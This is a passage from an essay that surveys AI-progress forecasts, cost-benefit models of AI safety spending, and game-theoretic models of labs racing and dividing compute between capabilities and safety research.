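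It's also unclear who belongs where on the curve. A researcher who works on recognising tumours is an AI expert but may know little more than an interested outsider about whether a superintelligent agent would obey people. Frontier-lab staff work most closely with the most capable models, but an executive at the same lab may have less direct contact with them. The curve supports two opposing charges equally well. Safety researchers can say that ordinary AI researchers are in the trough, too confident that engineers will keep AI under control. Their critics can say that safety researchers are too confident in a theory about machines that nobody has built.

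Producers aren't always the best judges of their own work. Myanna Lahsen spent time with climate modellers and interviewed them and the atmospheric scientists they worked with. She found that modellers were sometimes less able than some of the models' users to see the models' shortcomings. If the same is true of AI, it would be a mistake to defer to its builders merely because they built it. Even if the builders were the most uncertain about AI, they wouldn't necessarily be the most worried. Someone who can't tell whether the odds of disaster are 1% or 30% is much less certain than someone who is sure they are 20%, but not obviously more worried.

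### How well researchers foresaw AI's progress

One way to test researchers' judgement is to check their past forecasts against what happened. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers for many forecasts. Respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could, without help, build a payment-processing website from scratch, and download a large language model and train it further. By August 2026, the agents that Chen and colleagues used for safety research were training small language models in half an hour, so researchers seem to have got at least the second forecast about right.

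Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* highlights two other forecasts from the same survey, that AI would be able to create a Top 40 pop song and write a *New York Times* bestseller before 2030. These are harder to score because respondents estimated when a well-funded lab could do each task within a year if it tried, and a lab might be able to produce a bestseller but never try.

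The Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts that are easier to check. In 2022 it ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects of the questions and others "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities they assigned to what AI later achieved.

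| AI's achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

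Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Neither group underestimated technology in general, since both were too optimistic about green hydrogen. It cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

Across all 38 questions whose answers were known, extending the existing trend was more accurate than most individual forecasters. This gives some support to the people whom Field's respondent criticised for extending lines on graphs, although trends can break.

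The Institute now regularly surveys more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. In 2025 they put the chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 60%, or about 4% a year if spread evenly. AI did so in 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and that on 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Independent mathematicians verified the proof, which was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, the next day.

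A forecast of 60% by 2040 isn't wrong just because the event came early. But a quarter of the experts had put the chance at 30% or less, and even those who gave 81% probably didn't expect it within about a year. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected AI to solve the problem in 2035.

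The experts have also underestimated progress over much shorter periods. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, in hours of a human expert's time. In spring 2026 the best model managed tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the survey opened on 20 April, and by 8 May a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than four-fifths of the expected increase.

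Experts have revised their views only slightly. Those who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in both 2025 and spring 2026 raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06. Their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was still 2050.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The company heads had the strongest financial reason to exaggerate but were among the more accurate, which counts against dismissing a forecast because of who made it. Todd has long argued that AGI might come soon, but says his own forecasts were also too slow. Epoch AI, however, examined a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that respondents had overestimated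 progress on at least one benchmark.

### Why faster progress needn't mean greater danger

Someone who underestimated AI's progress can still be right about its danger, because how soon AI becomes powerful and what happens when it does are different questions.

Suppose that in 2023 a researcher expected machines to outdo people at every task by about 2047, and gave a 5% chance that this would end in disaster. The events of 2026 then persuade her that such machines will arrive by 2030. She can keep her 5% estimate, which may have been right, because she had always assumed that the machines would come. But she underestimated how urgent the problem was, and her estimate for a disaster before 2035 should rise sharply, perhaps from almost nothing to 3% or 4%.

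Speed can affect the eventual odds too. If alignment takes a fixed number of years to solve, the earlier AI arrives, the less time there is for that work. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes building better AI. It is much harder to test whether a superhuman system has the right goals, so safety could fall further behind. But faster progress can also lower someone's estimate, for instance if the new models are better behaved than expected. ESPAI's respondents became less worried on average between 2022 and 2023, even as they brought their forecasts forward.

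The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of the tournament's participants on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. This is weak evidence, because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so almost everyone did well on them.

The median expert on AI in the tournament gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts were more accurate about AI's progress, so perhaps their fears deserve more weight, but they were less accurate about hydrogen. They may have expected more of everything to happen, which helped them on AI benchmarks and hurt them on green technology. Nobody yet knows whether that tendency makes their extinction forecasts more accurate or less.

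The poor forecasting record undermines one reason for calm, the belief that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. In Field's survey, 42% agreed with that view, and anyone who relied on it now needs a better argument. The record does much less to weaken the position of a researcher who expected powerful AI to arrive quickly and remain under human control, since the forecasts that went wrong were mostly about what AI could do.

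## How much safety research would be enough

How much a government or a company should spend on preventing an AI disaster depends not only on the odds researchers give for one, but also on what people would give up to be safer and how much the spending would reduce the risk. Economists and philosophers have built models that combine these things. The models all depend on how much risk a given amount of safety work removes, or how much that work slows development, and nobody has measured either.

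### What a 1% risk is worth

American government agencies treat preventing one death as worth about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies that figure to AI. Removing a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's income (about $85,000 per American). Spread over ten years, that is about 12% of income a year.

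This sum counts only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They think a democratic government can't base its policy on the value of all future generations, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's national income in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people it threatened. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount, so the comparison shows only that people will pay a lot to avoid a risk of this size.

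Spending on AI safety might not remove the whole risk. Jones's model includes a formula for how much of it remains, which can be written as:

remaining risk = (1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × (1 − ξ)^(m × T)

Here δ is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything to reduce it, and φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the share of the removable risk that spending a whole year's national income would eliminate. People spend a share m of their income each year for T years. Jones's main example sets δ at 1%, φ and ξ at one half, and T at ten years.

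The formula assumes diminishing returns. Spending the first year's worth of income on safety removes half of the removable risk, the second removes a quarter, and the third an eighth. People should keep spending until one more dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones takes into account that giving up income hurts more when people have less of it left, and values the future slightly less than the present.

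In this example, the best m is 15.8% of national income. Over ten years that adds up to 1.58 years' income, which leaves 0.5^1.58, or 33%, of the removable risk. The total risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. When Jones changes one assumption at a time, the answer ranges from 5.9%, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if people also care about one future generation. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The average answer was 8.1%, but in a third of the runs the best amount was zero.

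### When the best amount is zero

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the value of life it is based on. Spending that much for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even eliminating the whole 1% risk would be worth 12% of income a year over those ten years.

This seems to be because the equation in Jones's March 2025 draft compares the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years' spending. With all ten years' costs included, the best amount in the main example is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The table shows the best share of income to spend each year after this correction, with Jones's other assumptions unchanged.

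| Risk over ten years if nobody spends anything | A year's income removes 20% of the removable risk | It removes 50% | It removes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 15.8% | 12.5% |

The bottom row has the same percentages that Jones reports for a 1% risk, so after the correction the risk must be ten times as high to justify the same spending. Someone who believes there is a 5% chance of extinction within ten years can still justify spending 8% of national income on preventing it. (ESPAI's median was also 5%, but over a longer period.) But at a 5% risk, lowering the effectiveness from 50% to 20% reduces the best amount from 8.3% to zero. Greater effectiveness can also reduce the best amount, as in the bottom row, because less money is then needed to remove most of the risk.

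### What the first $10 billion would buy

The zeros in the table don't show that current safety research is a waste of money, because Jones's formula describes spending on the scale of America's national income, about $29 trillion a year. Known spending on safety research is thousands of times smaller, and the first few billion dollars may work much better or much worse than the formula implies.

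Suppose the risk is 1%, half of it removable, and someone spends $10 billion on safety research. With ξ at one half, the money removes about one part in 4,000 of the removable risk. That saves about 400 American lives on average, worth $4 billion, which is less than the research costs. But the first $10 billion might pay for the best projects and remove a tenth of the removable risk. It would then save 170,000 American lives on average, worth $1.7 trillion. To break even, the research has to save 1,000 American lives on average, which means lowering the chance of extinction by about 3 in a million.

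Researchers can measure whether a training method makes a model less sycophantic, but not whether it lowers the chance of extinction by 3 in a million. They also don't know whether the returns on research spending diminish from the start. A half-finished method for controlling superintelligence may save nobody, so the first billions spent might achieve little unless more follow.

The case for spending 1% of national income, nearly $300 billion a year in America, therefore depends on the risk being fairly high or the research being very effective. Spending a few billion is much easier to justify, because a very small reduction in the risk would be worth that much.

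### Why sensible teams cut corners

Jones treats society as a single person who pays for safety and enjoys all the benefit. But when companies compete to build AI, each bears the burden of its own caution while the benefit goes to everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between teams.

Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI. The number e measures hostility. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as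 a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own ability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.99, it wins about 51% of the time and its expected payoff rises to about 0.505. The other team has the same reason to cut, and then the first has a reason to cut again.

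To find where this stops, suppose both teams have safety s and one cuts it by a small amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of letting the rival win is worth s × e, so the cut gains it d × s × e/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe, which costs it d/2. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ/(2e)

In the example, s is 0.5. A team that moved to 0.49 or 0.51 would do slightly worse, so neither team has a reason to change. But the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team expects a payoff of only 0.25, half of what it would get if both chose complete safety. Both therefore have too little safety even by their own selfish standards. People outside the race do worse still, because they face the same risk of disaster with no chance of winning.

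### Rivals, hostility and secrets

When n teams know nothing about anyone's ability, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(n × e), capped at 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
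| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually make the AI race more dangerous. A team that would win even if it were careful has something to lose by being reckless, but each team is less likely to be in that position when there are more of them. Less hostility between teams makes the race safer because they can then tolerate losing to a careful rival.

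Knowing the teams' abilities increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind can't be very cautious without losing its lead. If all the teams know each other's abilities and e is 1, the leader's level of safety equals its lead, so a team that is 0.1 ahead accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that information can also reduce the danger. Rivals may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or harder if they learn that they are close. This matters for proposals to publish how labs use their computing power, because rivals as well as regulators would see the figures.

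The model's unmeasured input, μ, sets how much winning depends on ability rather than on cutting corners. For two fully hostile teams that know nothing about either team's ability, the model's chance of disaster is 90% if μ is 0.2, 50% if μ is 1, and zero if μ is 2. The model also assumes that any team can have complete safety if it accepts the delay, but no lab knows how to make superintelligence completely safe at any speed. Safety research could help by discovering methods that work and by making them practical enough for a company in a race to use.

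*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also supports the basic argument, using a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Adding firms shifts resources towards speed, and in a large enough market, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. The real market is large. According to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and the labs will have to make a profit on that investment.

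*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of volunteers in an idealised AI race repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The main finding was that falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development, and their position in the race influenced them more than the level of risk did. The game is weak evidence about what the chief executive of a trillion-dollar company would do, but it suggests that a lab may become less careful when it falls behind, even if the danger hasn't changed.

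Even selfish players may choose not to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which self-interest can lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, because an uncontrolled AI would harm the winner too. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues is compatible with this, since two teams that know nothing about their own or each other's ability choose complete safety when hostility between them is low enough.

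### Dividing a lab's chips

A lab that decides to do more safety research has to take the computing power from something else. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one lab that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. At full speed, capabilities research gets 50% of the chips, safety research 5% and customers 45%. The model covers the 18 months between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

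The danger in any month is

(h + k × v) × exp(−S)

Here h is the danger of using an AI of the current ability, v is the speed at which ability is rising, and k is the danger that each unit of improvement adds. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the factor exp(−S) halves the danger each time S rises by about 0.69. H is the total danger over all the months, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which makes H about 1.39.

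If safety research gets a share f of the chips, S grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(f/5%))

Half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated chips, since a lab learns something just by studying models already in use. The other half comes from dedicated chips, with diminishing returns. Raising safety's share of the lab's chips from 5% to 20% speeds up learning by only half, and doubling the speed takes a 45% share.

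Suppose customers accept a loss of 11.5% of the services they would have had during the 18 months. If safety's share stays constant over that time, it can then be 14.8% instead of 5%, which is about 23% of the lab's R&D compute. (Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked for a third of R&D budgets.) Safety knowledge after 18 months is 2.11 instead of 1.55, which makes the danger at that point 43% lower. The chance of catastrophe over the whole period falls from 75% to 58%.

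The same sacrifice achieves more if most of the safety research happens early. In Gan's best plan of this kind, safety research starts with more than a third of the chips and is back to 5% by the time the AI is halfway to its final ability. Knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage. The chance of catastrophe falls to 51%, or to 14% if the chance at full speed was 25%. In both cases H falls by just under half.

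Further sacrifices reduce the risk by less and less. If customers give up three times as much, the best plan of this kind lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 36%, and six times as much lowers it to 30%. Gan's model can be used to find the safest plan for a given sacrifice, but not to decide how large a sacrifice is enough. A lab that got from 75% to 51% would have used its chips well, but it would still be more likely than not to cause a catastrophe.

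### Who should give up compute

Taking chips from customers immediately reduces the services they receive. Taking them from capabilities research improves safety more, about 25% more per chip in the main example, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But it also delays better models and the end of the 18-month period, after which the lab no longer needs chips for capabilities research and can give them to customers.

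The loss of services from that last delay depends on how many of the freed chips customers can use. If they can use all of them, their share rises to 95% at the end, and each month of delay loses a lot of services. Taking chips from capabilities research then removes about a quarter less risk than taking them from customers, for the same loss of services. If customers can't use the freed chips, for instance because the lab built them for training, their share stays at 45% and delay loses little. Taking chips from capabilities research then removes about a third more risk than taking them from customers, for the same loss.

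Taking extra chips for safety from customers is as good as taking them from capabilities research when customers can use 63.5% of the chips after the period ends. Above that threshold, the extra chips should come from customers. Below it, some should also come from capabilities research.

The threshold depends on how much customers value extra services. Gan assumes the value rises with the square root of the amount, so four times the service is worth twice as much. If it rises only with the fourth root, the threshold is 240%, which is more than customers can ever use, so capabilities research should always contribute. If the value rises with the three-quarter power, the threshold falls to 43%, and customers should pay in both of the cases above.

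The starting shares of chips also matter, because if capabilities research begins with more than 64%, slowing it causes so little delay that it should give up as many chips as customers can use. Anthropic's accounts for early 2026 show that at least 73% of its spending on compute went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the chips for its extra safety research should come from capabilities research. But that 73% includes free users and some safety research, so the share for capabilities research may be below 64%.

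### If safety research works less well

The number that matters most in this model is 0.086, the amount of safety knowledge a month of research adds at full speed. Gan derived it from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, rather than from observation. The Project judged that a strict system of safety checks would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause in capabilities research, and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for such a pause to help that much.

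The next table shows the results when Gan changes that productivity but keeps the underlying dangers the same. The last column is for a plan that gives safety a constant 14.5% of the chips, all taken from customers.

| Productivity of safety research | Catastrophe with 5% for safety | Catastrophe with 14.5% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| One and a half times 0.086 | 51% | 31% |
| 0.086 | 75% | 58% |
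| Half of 0.086 | 94% | 88% |
| A quarter of 0.086 | 98% | 97% |

The extra chips cut the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points in the top row and by about 1 point in the bottom row. When safety research works badly, the world is in more danger and the research does less to reduce it.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists in every field, perhaps because such an AI could help to align its successors. If the danger from using the AI instead continues after that point, and only further safety research reduces it, the chance of catastrophe is above 99% with or without the extra chips. The model's 51% therefore assumes that the most powerful AI is safe just because people kept control of it during those 18 months.

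### When rivals respond

The lab in that model follows a regulator's instructions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same assumptions about danger to three labs racing for a commercial prize. Each lab takes account of only a third of the danger its own speed adds, but gets the full benefit of a better chance of winning. With 5% of their chips used for safety, the three labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

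If a regulator makes all three labs spend 25% of their chips on safety, they respond by raising capabilities research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. If the labs also share a limit on capabilities research, set at the level that is best for the three together, the chance falls to 4%.

That contrast is probably too strong. The labs in this model earn nothing from customers during the race, so they can take every chip away from customers, which no real company could afford. The common limit is also extreme. Even with 5% for safety, it cuts capabilities research to less than a thousandth of the labs' chips and stretches the 18 months to 69. If the limit can delay AI by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe is still 47%. But the basic worry is reasonable, since a company that feels safer may decide it can go faster.

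*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result in a different way. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety advances at its own steady rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of safety. Faster safety progress makes the firms more likely to hold back. But if the risk grows in proportion to the gap, an all-out race is still possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.
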